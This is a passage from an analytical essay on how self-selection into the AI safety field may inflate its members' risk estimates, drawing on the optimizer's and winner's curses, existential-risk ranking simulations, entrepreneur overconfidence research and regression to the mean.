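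The comparison is imperfect because analysts have a special reason to hide bad news. A gloomy forecast can lose their employer business with the company. Nobody pays sceptics to keep quiet about AI risk, but most people who look into a danger and conclude that it is small still go back to their own work and publish nothing about it.

Direct evidence on whether worried AI experts are better informed is weak. Field found only a slight link between concern and familiarity with safety concepts. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" correlated at only −0.23 with calling catastrophic risks overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The safety researchers knew more than other respondents about safety concepts and slightly less about the empirical side of machine learning. Which group counts as better informed therefore depends on which knowledge matters for the question,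 and that is part of what the groups disagree about.

Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed. If the sceptics were sceptical only because they lacked a few basic facts, the warnings should have had more effect, although five minutes of reading can't replace years of study.

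Asking people how much of their estimate comes from private evidence would help a little, but they may not know. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) models judges who all have the same background information, and a few of them, the "mavens", also have observations of their own. It warns that real judges can't be expected to separate the two perfectly. The person who collects the answers can't separate them perfectly either. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out that any weight given to a forecast applies to both its private and its shared information, which is a problem for every method of combining estimates.

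A more promising test is to have people exchange their reasons. If their estimates differ because each person has private evidence, explaining that evidence should make the estimates converge. But participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament mostly failed to persuade each other. A better survey would also seek out people who studied the question seriously and then chose other work. If they know as much as the field's members but are much less worried, the field's knowledge isn't a reason to accept its average estimate.

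### Which arguments people find and pass on

Exchanging reasons works less well if selection has already affected which reasons people have developed. Some people in the effective altruism community worry that a small, capable group has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no comparable group has worked on the arguments against. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and puts the danger at one in a million is unlikely to spend a career arguing against it. Their objections remain undeveloped, and people in the field, who have had years to prepare, can usually answer them.

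Suppose there are ten sound arguments for a higher estimate and ten for a lower one, each worth 0.3 in log-odds, so that the full set cancels out. Worried people do most of the searching and find eight of the arguments for a higher estimate but only four for a lower one. A reader who weighs all twelve correctly still ends up 1.2 too high in log-odds, at 15% instead of 5%. The reader's only mistake is to treat the arguments in circulation as a fair sample.

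A good reader would ask how hard each side had searched for arguments. If one side has found eight arguments, which is 80% of those available to it, and the other has found four, which is 40%, then each side has ten arguments in total. But nobody knows these percentages, and people who disagree about AI risk will probably disagree about them too.

Readers also drop out partway through an argument. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell on arguments presented in several rounds, where people who find one round unconvincing leave before the next. Suppose there are five rounds and 70% of listeners accept each one, regardless of what they thought of the others. Then 70% of the people who hear all five rounds believe the conclusion, but only 17% of a random group would accept every round if they all had to hear the whole argument (0.7⁵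 = 0.17).

The believers in this example can truthfully say that most people who have studied the case in depth agree with it. They can also truthfully say that, whichever step made a particular sceptic leave, most people who heard that step found it convincing. Both statements hold whether or not the conclusion is true. Another comment in the thread adds that a weak early argument can protect later ones by driving away the critics who would have tested them.

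Raemon, another participant, gave a reason to trust the field anyway. After four years of reading the critics, Raemon had become more worried, because many of them didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Noosphere89 accepted this as some evidence, but thought that selection limits how much anyone can learn from such exchanges. Trammell's model supports that objection, because it predicts that critics will look unconvincing to the people who stayed. But it doesn't predict that critics will misunderstand the case. An outsider could check whether they do by asking them to restate the argument before they attack it.

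The imbalance should also shrink with time. AI risk has been argued about publicly for decades, AI companies have the money and motive to look for reassuring arguments, and later arguments usually matter less than earlier ones. If the search in the illustration continued until it had found all ten arguments for worry and eight against, the reader's error would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and the estimate would be 8.8%. It is hard to judge how close the real debate is to that point, because doing so would require finding the missing arguments.

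Selection of arguments also means the two kinds of error are no longer separate. In the basic model, who joins has no effect on the shared error c. But people who join because they are worried write the books and papers that the next generation of the pool reads, so differences between people in one generation can become a shared error in the next. A survey of selection gaps would not detect this, or might even show an improvement, because a shared error that raises everyone's estimate makes the gap smaller.

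## How this differs from the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse

When people choose something because of a noisy estimate, the estimate tends to be wrong in the direction that favored the choice. In the *optimizer's curse*, people who choose the best-looking of several options are usually disappointed. In the *winner's curse*, the highest bidder in an auction tends to overpay. The selection gap in a self-selected field is related to both, but the standard correction for the optimizer's curse only reduces the gap and doesn't eliminate it. The table also includes the *unilateralist's curse*, in which one person's mistake is enough to commit everyone.

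| | Who judges | What they judge | Who or what gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer's curse | One person | Many options | The option with the highest estimate |
| Winner's curse | Many bidders | One object | The highest bidder |
| Unilateralist's curse | Many people | One action | Anyone who favours it, and one is enough |
| Self-selected field | Many people | One question | Everyone above the entry threshold |

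### One judge and many options

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider a person who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. In the simplest example, there are three options, all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the person expects to gain 0.85, on average, from an option worth nothing.

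The overestimate grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. It is 0.56 with two options and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty.

The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out in two steps. Write V for an option's estimate and μ for its true value. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then:

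V_k − μ_k ≥ V_k − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first step holds because b is truly the best, so μ_b is at least as large as μ_k. The second holds because k has the highest estimate, so V_k is at least as large as V_b. The last expression is the error in the estimate of one fixed option, which averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more. It averages more than zero if there is any chance of choosing wrongly. The proof doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors.

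Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that choosing the option with the highest estimate can still be a good decision even when that estimate is too optimistic.

Errors that all the options share do less harm than independent ones. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options, each of which the analyst is equally likely to overrate or underrate by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the analyst has a 75% chance of overrating at least one option and will then choose an overrated one. If the errors always match, the chance is 50%, and the estimate for the chosen option is right on average. Shared errors cancel out of the selection gap for the same reason.

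Three equal options are also the worst case, since even a perfect analyst couldn't tell them apart. Smith and Winkler tried spacing out the true values and found that the overestimate fell, but their simulation contained a mistake. Their 2007 correction puts the expected overestimate at 0.54 standard deviations instead of 0.22 for true values of −1, 0 and 1, and at 0.21 instead of 0.05 for −2, 0 and 2. The curse therefore persists even when the options are easy to tell apart, since in the last case the analyst picks the right one 92% of the time. The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

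### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about an option's value, and to combine it with a prior expectation of what such options are usually worth. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the combination is a weighted average:

corrected estimate = prior mean + k × (estimate − prior mean)

k = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

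Both spreads are standard deviations. The *shrinkage factor* k is close to 1 if the estimates are accurate and close to 0 if they are mostly noise.

*The best cause will disappoint you*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, applies this to imaginary charities whose true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. If the errors have a standard deviation of 50, k is 0.8 and an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. If the errors have a standard deviation of 200, k is 0.2 and the same estimate becomes 50.

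Shrinkage can therefore change which option ranks first. In simulations with fifteen charities of each kind, one of the noisier charities had the highest raw estimate 93% of the time. Shrinkage raised the share of correct choices between the two kinds from about 30% to 75%.

The correction removes the bias completely if the prior is right. A corrected estimate is the average true value of all the options that could have produced the evidence. The choice between options uses only that same evidence, so knowing which option won gives no reason to lower its estimate again. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves this and also warns that if the analyst's prior is wider than the real spread of values, the estimates don't shrink enough and some of the curse remains. Past trials give at least some idea of the real spread for charities, but nobody has a list of true extinction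 risks from which to calculate one.

### One object and many bidders

In an auction, several bidders compete for the same object. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the winner's curse in 1971 after noticing that drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had earned less than the industry expected. Thaler (1988) explains in *The Winner's Curse* that a tract of seabed is worth roughly the same to every company, but their experts' estimates of the oil in it vary enormously. The winner is usually a company whose experts guessed too high. According to an excerpt in Fortune (2025) from a new edition of Thaler's book, the engineers' insight was that the auctions a company wins are not a random sample of the ones it bids in.

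Thaler describes an experiment in which business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. Their average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average even though the group as a whole guessed too low. Similarly, if nearly everyone in the pool finds extinction hard to take seriously, the pool's average estimate could be below the truth while the self-selected field's is above it.

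A careful bidder avoids the curse by estimating what the object is worth given that their bid wins. A win means that everyone else's estimate was probably lower, which matters more when there are more rivals. Capen and his colleagues wrote that a company should feel "ill" after winning against 50 others.

People find this kind of reasoning difficult. In another experiment that Thaler reports, students had to bid for a company whose value to its owners was equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. It was worth 50% more to the bidder. The owners knew the value and would accept any bid at or above it. A bid of $60 loses money on average, though it looks sensible because the company is worth $75 to the bidder on average. The owners accept $60 only if the company is worth $60 or less to them. Those values average $30, or $45 to the bidder. Every positive bid loses money on average,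 yet over 90% of participants made one. In a follow-up, 69 students played 20 rounds with feedback, and only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

Thaler also discusses corporate takeovers, which have a threshold much like the one in the basic model. In Richard Roll's account, a company bids for another if it values the target above the market price. The market price already averages many investors' opinions, so most bidders have overestimated the target's value. Roll uses this to explain why buyers pay large premiums and gain little. The same rule describes a person who takes up a cause because they think it is more important than most people do.

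### One question and many judges

The Bayesian correction works for one person making many choices, but it isn't enough for a field, where many people have answered the same question.

Suppose a danger is equally likely to be serious or minor, and 100 people study it independently. Each has an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion, and those who conclude that the danger is serious join the field. They all know how reliable they are, so each member puts the chance that the danger is serious at 80%, which is the correct Bayesian answer given their own evidence.

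About 80 of the 100 people join the field if the danger is serious, and about 20 join if it is minor. Across the two cases, 80 of every 100 joiners are right, which matches their 80% estimates, so none of them is overconfident. But the field's average estimate is 80% in both cases. When the danger is minor, all 20 members are wrong in the same direction, so averaging their answers doesn't reduce the error. The average over all 100 people, including those who stayed out, would have been useful because it is 68% if the danger is serious and 32% if it is minor.

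The two results are consistent because more people join a field when the danger is serious. Averaged over everyone who joins, members are right as often as they expect to be, even though the members of fields that form around minor dangers are always too worried. An outsider who wants to know about AI has only one question, so good average calibration gives little assurance that the members are right about it.

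The reference case shows the same thing on a continuous scale. Suppose the reference pool's raw estimates differ entirely because of idiosyncratic error. Everyone has a prior centred on 5% that is as wide as the spread of errors, so k is 0.5 and they all move their estimates halfway towards 5%. The pool's spread falls to 1.2. With an entry threshold of 7%, the field's average falls from 31% to 15% and the selection gap falls from 2.15 to 1.20. The field's average is still three times the pool's because the people who join are still the ones with positive errors, which shrinkage has made smaller but not removed.

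People often choose among several causes, and the optimizer's curse in each person then produces a selection gap in every field. Suppose AI, pandemics and nuclear war all carry a true risk of 5%. Everyone's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2.4, and everyone works on the danger they rate highest. Each field gets a third of the people, who on average put their own danger at 29% and the other two at about 2% each. As a result, people in each field think the other two fields are exaggerating.

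### What a member can learn from who stayed out

Like a careful bidder, a member of the field can draw conclusions from other people's decisions not to join. In the example with 100 judges, each person who finds the danger serious multiplies the odds that it is serious by four (0.8/0.2), and each who finds it minor divides them by four. A member who starts at 80% should drop to 50% after learning that one equally careful colleague looked into the matter and declined to join, and to 20% after learning of a second. In this example, members' opinions add no information beyond how many people joined, so a member who learns that only 20 of the 100 did can be practically certain that the danger is minor, even though every other member also says 80%.

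The basic model works similarly. With t and σ as before, and f for the share of the pool that joins, the pool's average is

m = t − σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − f)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the normal curve back into a number of standard deviations. In the reference case, a member who knew the threshold, the spread and the 44% share could work back to the pool's 5%. If people disagree only because of noise, then even a member whose own estimate is 60% should move nearly all the way to 5%, since one opinion counts for little against a whole pool of equally good ones. But 5% is below the entry threshold of 7%. Every member would conclude that they shouldn't have joined.

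In practice, a member would need to know why people stayed out, because most of them have never considered AI safety or couldn't do the work. Suppose, in the example with 100 judges, that 90% of people would never join whatever they concluded. Each refusal is then weak evidence, and it takes about 22 of them, instead of one, to lower a member's belief that the danger is serious from 80% to 50%. The size of the field is informative only if the member knows that 90% figure, because 2% of the pool would end up in the field either if the danger is minor and 90% would never join, or if the danger is serious and 97.5% would never join.

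The soft-threshold model has the same weakness. In the earlier example, where 2% of the pool joins, raising the pool's average belief from 5% to 12.5% increases the share who join only to 2.7%. Better salaries could easily have the same effect. In AI safety, a member can therefore learn very little from the headcount alone. Even from a perfect count, a member could infer only the pool's average belief, including any shared error, and a member with better evidence than the rest shouldn't adopt that average completely.

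### When one person can act for everyone

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies cases in which several well-meaning people could each take the same action alone. One example is the release of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released them, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

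In their model, the action has a true value V and each of N people estimates it with an independent error. If F(d) is the probability that an error is no larger than d, the probability that at least one person thinks the action worthwhile is

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the action is harmful, with a value of −1, and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. One person would go ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

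The remedy is again to condition on being the one who acts. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious people should be if the true values of such actions are normally distributed around zero, with the same spread as the errors in people's estimates. If only one person is able to act, they should do so when their estimate is above 0. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest rules that need no calculation, such as a majority vote.

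The unilateralist's curse gets worse as more people are able to act, because only the highest estimate matters and it tends to be more extreme in a larger group. A selection gap depends on the share of the pool that joins, not on the number of people. In the unilateralist's curse, one person's mistake can also commit the whole group, whereas someone who joins AI safety because they overestimated the risk may waste part of a career but doesn't commit anyone else to anything.

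Bostrom and colleagues raise a difficulty with voting that involves both problems. If only people capable of an action can vote on it, the vote may be skewed, because some of the people excluded may have once judged the action a bad idea and stopped developing the skills for it. Polling only AI safety researchers about AI risk leaves out sceptics in the same way.

### Ranking existential threats

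In June 2026, titotal used the optimizer's curse to argue that the top estimates of existential risk are probably far too high. The post, *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, describes a simulation in which one researcher assesses and ranks 100 possible threats to humanity.

The true probabilities follow a *power law*, a distribution in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. Its exponent is 2, so a risk ten times as large has a hundredth of the probability density. The smallest true risk is 1 in 10 million. The researcher's errors multiply or divide the true probability. Measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two, so about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. The program caps estimates at 100%.

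Over several thousand runs, the researcher overestimated the top-ranked threat by a median factor of more than 50,000. Typically, the threat appeared to have about a 1 in 100 chance of ending humanity when its real chance was about 1 in a million.

Most of this follows from Smith and Winkler's arithmetic. The highest of 100 standard normal errors averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If each standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, the highest error averages five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. The true risks vary so much less than the errors that the ranking mostly reflects the errors.

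titotal varied the assumptions one at a time:

| Change | Effect on the overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| 10 threats | About 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | About a million times |
| Exponent of 4 | Little change |
| Exponent of 1.5 (more large risks) | Noticeably smaller |
| Errors larger or smaller by one order of magnitude | About 100 times larger or smaller |
| Every threat underrated 1,000 times on average | Still at least ten times too high |

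The error in the last row lowers the estimate for every threat by the same factor, so it doesn't change which threat ranks highest. titotal could also produce an underestimate, or a trillionfold overestimate, by setting several parameters to extreme values at once.

Another version had 50 well-understood threats, with errors of one order of magnitude, and 50 speculative ones, with errors of two. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. titotal compares this with Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which rates the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. titotal argues that if Ord also considered the AI estimate much more uncertain, he could reasonably conclude after a correction that nuclear war was the bigger threat.

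### Objections to the simulation

The commenter dan.pandori objected that the result comes from the parameters. In the simulation, nearly all the true risks are between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, while the errors span about eight orders of magnitude. dan.pandori thought the range of true risks was much too narrow and the range of errors probably too wide. In reply, titotal reran the simulation with an exponent of 1.5 and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold.

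The reply shows that the curse still occurs under milder assumptions, but that the headline number no longer holds. A rough calculation with normal distributions gives a similar result. If true risks and errors both have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the highest estimate among 100 threats is about 3,500 times too high. If the errors have a standard deviation of only one order of magnitude, it is about 13 times too high.

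titotal based the size of the errors on how much experts disagree, which can be a great deal. In a survey that titotal describes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. But such disagreement reflects idiosyncratic error and, as dan.pandori noted, aggregate estimates are less noisy than individual ones. If people rank threats by the average of many opinions, the relevant errors are the ones that experts share about each threat, which could be smaller or larger than the disagreement.

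Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model rules out high risks almost by assumption. This is close to true, because with these settings a randomly chosen threat has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of a true risk above 5%. Any estimate that high is therefore almost certainly an error. Jack_S added that the simulated researcher never updates on evidence, whereas several people independently identified AI as a danger, often well before anyone ranked the threats, and have since gained more evidence from later developments.

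titotal's post anticipates part of this. If rankings were mostly noise, different groups should put different threats on top, but AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics keep recurring. titotal suggests that the groups influenced each other, so that an early overestimate spread from the first AI safety writers to effective altruism and beyond. Jack_S found it implausible that this could explain the concern of people with such different backgrounds as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers in China. The simulation can't settle the matter, since it contains only one researcher.

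Jim Buhler questioned the prior. A charity evaluator who has seen many health programmes knows roughly how good they tend to be, and can shrink a surprising result towards that average. It is much less clear what average an estimate of AI risk should shrink towards, or whether AI belongs in the same group as asteroids and supervolcanoes. This seems the most serious difficulty, because the right amount of shrinkage depends on both. If the group contains a few very dangerous technologies among many harmless ones, a high estimate deserves much more trust than it gets under titotal's power law.

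Whatever the right correction is, it concerns the choice of threat, since nobody in the simulation joins or leaves a field. The reference case's selection gap of 2.15 multiplies the field's odds by about 8.6 compared with the pool's, which is a different effect from the one titotal's factor of 50,000 measures.

titotal considers the objection that someone who gives a probability only for AI has never ranked anything. The reply is that people get asked about AI, and not about supervolcanoes, because others have already ranked it highly, and that those who share the same faulty beliefs will make the same error. If so, the overestimate is mostly a shared error, and the gap between safety researchers and other AI researchers is little evidence for or against it.

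## Evidence from business founders and laboratory choices

Business founders, like people who join AI safety, act on uncertain estimates, but most founders find out within a few years how their business turned out. According to research that Hogarth and Karelaia cite, about half of new firms close within four years, and the owners consider roughly two thirds of those to be failures. Yet in a survey of 2,994 founders, 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, while only 39% were that confident about businesses like theirs.

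Researchers have often blamed business failures on overconfidence. Hogarth and Karelaia argue that many founders would fail, and would look overconfident in surveys, even if potential founders as a group judged themselves correctly.

### A model of who starts a business

In the working-paper version of their model, each potential founder has a true level of skill, Y, and an estimate of it, X. Both follow a standard normal distribution, so people are right about themselves on average. The correlation between X and Y, written ρ, measures how well they know themselves. (It is a different ρ from the correlation between belief and inclination to join in the basic model.)

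A business succeeds if its founder's true skill is above a cutoff, which is higher in markets with room for fewer firms. Everyone who enters pays a fixed cost, and those who succeed earn more the further their skill exceeds the cutoff. People know how unreliable their skill estimates are, and enter only if they would make money on average, given their estimate X. They therefore enter only when X is above a second cutoff, which works like the entry threshold in the basic model.

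For each combination of settings, Hogarth and Karelaia simulated 50,000 populations of 100 people. These are the results when ρ is 0.5:

| Average self-estimate | People skilled enough to succeed | People who enter | Entrants who fail | Non-entrants who would have succeeded | Entrants who overestimate their skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 69% | 79% | 24% | 42% | 58% |
| Correct | 31% | 11% | 35% | 26% | 83% |
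| Correct | 16% | 1.4% | 38% | 15% | 93% |
| Too low by 0.9 | 69% | 46% | 15% | 56% | 30% |
| Too low by 0.9 | 31% | 1.7% | 20% | 30% | 65% |
| Too low by 0.9 | 16% | 0.1% | 22% | 16% | 81% |

(Hogarth and Karelaia give the cost of entry as 0.1, but the cutoffs they report fit a cost of 0.4.)

In the toughest market, 93% of entrants overestimate their skill, compared with half of the whole population. A survey of active founders would find widespread overconfidence, even though the population is not overconfident on average. The survey would also miss people who stayed out but would have succeeded, because businesses that were never started leave no record, unlike visible failures. Out of 1,000 people, about 14 enter this market and five of them fail, while about 150 of those who stay out would have succeeded.

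Imperfect judgement alone can produce a high failure rate, but overconfidence among entrants also requires people to take their first estimates of their skill at face value. People in the model know that ρ is 0.5, so someone who rates their own skill at 2 standard deviations above average expects it to be only 1 above, and decides whether to enter on that basis. Some still fail, because entering is a gamble that pays off on average but not every time. The simulation, however, measures overestimation from the unadjusted estimate, which is 2 in this example. If founders reported the adjusted figure, entrants would be right about themselves on average and would still fail 38% of the time.

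The lower half of the table shows what happens when people underrate themselves by 0.9 standard deviations on average. Fewer enter, but between 15% and 22% of those who do still fail. Hogarth and Karelaia describe this as excess entry "even when everyone is underconfident", which is slightly too strong, because 18% of this population still overestimate their skill. In the two tougher markets, the overestimators account for all the failures. The cutoff for entering is higher there than the cutoff for succeeding, so anyone who underrates their skill and still enters is bound to succeed. In the easiest market, some people who underestimate themselves also fail, and they make up about 8% of the failures.

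Making people more confident reduces missed successes but increases failures. In the toughest market, if the average self-estimate goes from 0.9 too low to 0.9 too high, the share of non-entrants who would have succeeded falls from 16% to 13%, but the failure rate rises from 22% to 55%. Better self-knowledge lowers both rates. When people are right on average, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the failure rate from 38% to 8% and missed successes from 15% to 10%.

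### How much of the excess entry is overconfidence

In the model, a high failure rate doesn't require overconfidence, but real founders could still be overconfident. Experiments can help separate the two explanations, though they need careful interpretation. In 1999, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo asked participants whether to enter a market with limited room, where payoffs depended on each entrant's rank. More people entered when a test of skill decided the ranks than when chance did, and Camerer and Lovallo concluded that participants overrated their relative skill. Hogarth and Karelaia reply that staying out of a crowded market makes sense for people who know nothing about their rank. Even weak evidence of skill gives some of them a good reason to enter, so entry can rise without overconfidence.

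*Entrepreneurial failure* (Artinger and Powell, 2016) tested both explanations in the same experiments. Selection on random errors in people's estimates accounted for 60% of the excess entry. Random error alone should keep people out of good markets about as often as it leads them into bad ones, but participants entered bad markets more often than they stayed out of good ones. Participants' measured confidence also helped to explain the excess.

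Washington University in St. Louis' *Don't always credit/blame innovator behavior* (2018) reports a similar argument by Daniel Elfenbein and colleagues. They built a computational model of decisions to start or close a business, and concluded that too much research had blamed mistakes on individual bias.

### Do people correct for having chosen?

J. Richard Harrison and James G. March described the disappointment behind the optimizer's curse in 1984, more than two decades before Smith and Winkler named it. INSEAD Knowledge's *Why Entrepreneurs Fail* calls Hogarth and Karelaia's result a rediscovery of this earlier work. Harrison and March's version is more general because it covers choices among any number of alternatives, not only whether to start a business.

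People who know about this effect can lower their expectations to allow for it. In *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova (2018) ran four experiments with students and managers to test whether they do. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, participants estimated the sale prices of houses, the scores of job candidates or the money in jars. Their estimates were generally unbiased when they judged options one at a time, but they significantly overestimated the best option when they judged a set.

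Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm* describes one of the house experiments. Participants looked at listing sheets from recent sales, picked the house they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. They overestimated its price, compared with their estimates for single houses that the researchers assigned at random. The random houses are a useful comparison because people are as likely to underestimate their prices as to overestimate them. The overestimates were larger when there were more options, when the true values were closer together and when people were less certain of them, as the statistical explanation predicts.

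The main rival explanation is motivated reasoning. After people choose a house or a job, they may come to think better of it to justify their decision. This would raise their estimates only after the choice. In another experiment, Tong and colleagues therefore asked for estimates beforehand and found that participants already overestimated the houses they went on to choose, which motivated reasoning of this kind can't explain.

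Evidence on the effect of choosing itself is mixed. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, using options that were effectively identical, such as lottery tickets with the same chance of winning. Being able to choose rarely made people more hopeful about the result. But in a laboratory study, Krusper compared people who chose a product with people who were given it. Choosing widened the gap between people's opinions of the two products on offer, mostly by lowering their opinion of the one they had turned down.

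Bias can also begin before a person makes a choice. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) showed 68 entrepreneurs in Korea and the United States a business proposal for either a laundry additive or a coating for wooden furniture. After an introduction, the entrepreneurs read four pieces of information that the researchers had written and pretested to favour neither accepting nor rejecting the proposal. The entrepreneurs tended to read this information as support for whichever decision they were already leaning towards. Their average confidence rose from 31 to 53 on a 100-point scale, and their sense of their own bias was essentially unrelated to how biased they were.

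The same thing happened to people who turned the proposal down. If it also happens to people deciding whether to work on AI safety, those who join would become too sure that AI is dangerous, and those who stay out would become too sure that it isn't. Their estimates would move apart before anyone joined, and the basic model would wrongly attribute all of the difference to selection.

*From Noise to Bias* (Feiler and Tong, 2022) reports five experiments on launching new products. Participants' forecasts were unbiased for products considered in isolation but too high for the products they chose to launch. More complicated information increased this overconfidence, even when it was equivalent to a simpler version. A second, independent forecast for the chosen product significantly reduced the overconfidence, although the second forecaster had the same information. The second forecaster hadn't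 chosen the product, so there was no reason for their forecast to be too high.

In the reference case, a member of the field estimates 31% on average, and a randomly chosen member of the pool estimates 5%. For illustration, averaging one estimate of each kind in log-odds gives about 13%. Asking a second member of the field wouldn't help, because that person passed the same threshold.

### How far this applies to AI risk

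These experiments make it more plausible that people who joined AI safety partly because of their risk estimates don't discount those estimates to account for this. But the tasks were short and concerned houses and jars of money, while people spend months or years choosing a career. Some people in AI safety also know about the optimizer's curse and may try to correct for it.

The founders' model applies less fully to AI risk, because each founder judges a different business. In the toughest market, with ρ at 0.5, entrants rate themselves 2.6 standard deviations above average and their true skill is 1.3 above, so half of their apparent advantage is real. Hogarth and Karelaia's 2012 article applies the same reasoning to judgements of business opportunities, which also differ between founders. But the risk from AI is the same for everyone, so companies that bid for the same tract of seabed are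 a closer comparison.

For the same reason, the founders' adjustment for unreliable estimates would reduce the selection gap in AI safety but not close it, as with the Bayesian correction in the reference case. Researchers can also check for a general bias among founders by looking at many companies' results, but AI safety researchers are all predicting a single outcome.

Founders may have stronger personal reasons to overestimate than AI safety researchers do, since it is flattering to think highly of one's own business. Few people want to believe that AI will cause a catastrophe, so the part of excess entry that Artinger and Powell linked to confidence may have no equivalent in AI safety. But people who work on a danger have a reason to think it is important.

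Founders get quicker feedback than AI safety researchers, who may wait decades to learn how the risk turned out, but it seems to correct founders less than one might expect. Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022), in *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, followed about 1,000 firms in Utah for 13 months. Founders who received no special help overestimated the next month's revenue growth by 5%, which would compound to 80% over a year. Even in firms at least seven years old, the median overestimate was 4%.

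Every month, the researchers reminded some founders of their past errors, but the reminders didn't reduce the overestimates. Founders without reminders tended to forget their mistakes, and those with reminders blamed them on outside events. The researchers helped another group form and test hypotheses about their own businesses, and the founders who put more effort into the testing became less overconfident. AI safety researchers can test some of their narrower claims similarly, for example by predicting how a new model will behave, but accurate predictions wouldn't directly show how likely a catastrophe is.

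Even accurate records can mislead if they include only the projects that went ahead. *Investment strategy and selection bias* models investors who judge a new project by the average return on similar projects that others carried out. They invest too much because their data leave out the projects that earlier investors rejected.

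## Whether estimates should fall after people join

In Feiler and Tong's experiments on new products, a forecast from a second person who hadn't chosen the product reduced overconfidence. Asking the same person twice can have a similar effect. Someone who joined AI safety after an unusually worried month will probably be less worried when surveyed a year later. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*: people picked for an extreme reading tend to give a less extreme one next time. If people join because of their estimates, and those estimates fluctuate, the field's average should fall after they join, even if nobody learns anything new.

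### The size of the fall

Split each answer a person gives into a lasting part s, which they would give again, and passing noise u, which comes from mood, the morning's news or a slip of the keyboard:

first reading = s + u₁

second reading = s + u₂

The noise averages zero, has the same spread both times, and is independent of the lasting part, s, and of the noise on the other occasion. *Reliability*, written r, is the share of the variation in estimates that persists when the same people are asked again. If the estimates have variance σ², then s has variance rσ² and the noise has variance (1 − r)σ².

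The two readings have only s in common, so their covariance is rσ². Dividing this by the variance of the first reading gives the slope of the line that best predicts the second reading from the first, and σ² cancels out to leave r. With m as the pool's mean:

expected second reading = m + r × (first reading − m)

This example uses the reference case with an illustrative r of 0.6. The people who pass the 7% threshold average 31% on the first reading, which is 2.15 above the pool in log-odds. On the second reading, they should average 0.6 × 2.15 = 1.29 above the pool, which is 16%. About a third of them would now be below the threshold and wouldn't join if judged on the new reading alone. The average for the people who stayed out rises from about 1% to 1.9%.

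The pool as a whole doesn't change, because other people have drifted to the extremes in the meantime. A third reading of the field would average 16% again, because the noise that helped people over the threshold has already gone. The remaining gap of 1.29 comes from lasting differences between people, so asking again won't remove it.

### When the prediction holds

Surveys can show this fall only if the first estimate they record is the one that led people to join. Suppose researchers survey the field three years after everyone joined and again two years later. The average is 16% both times, because the noise in the year-three estimates is unrelated to why people joined. Repeated surveys of established safety researchers can't show the fall because it happened before the first survey.

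People also rarely choose a career based on one day's impression. If everyone in the reference case averaged ten separate readings before deciding, most of the noise would cancel out. The field's average estimate would start at about 24% and fall only to 22%.

For estimates to fall after people join, the noise also has to be temporary. A person who misread an important paper years ago and never checked it will give the same wrong estimate every time. If all the differences between people came from errors like this, r would be 1 and estimates would not fall, even though every difference was a mistake. The formula looks like Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse, but their shrinkage factor depends on how close estimates are to the truth, while r, the reliability, depends only on how close they are to the same person's other estimates.

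### People who have already corrected

A careful person might allow for noise in their first impression before deciding whether to join. Suppose everyone in the reference pool knows that r is 0.6, so a person whose first impression is 31% corrects it to 16%. If people join when their corrected estimate is above 7%, about 40% of the pool joins, with an average of 17%, still more than three times the pool's 5%.

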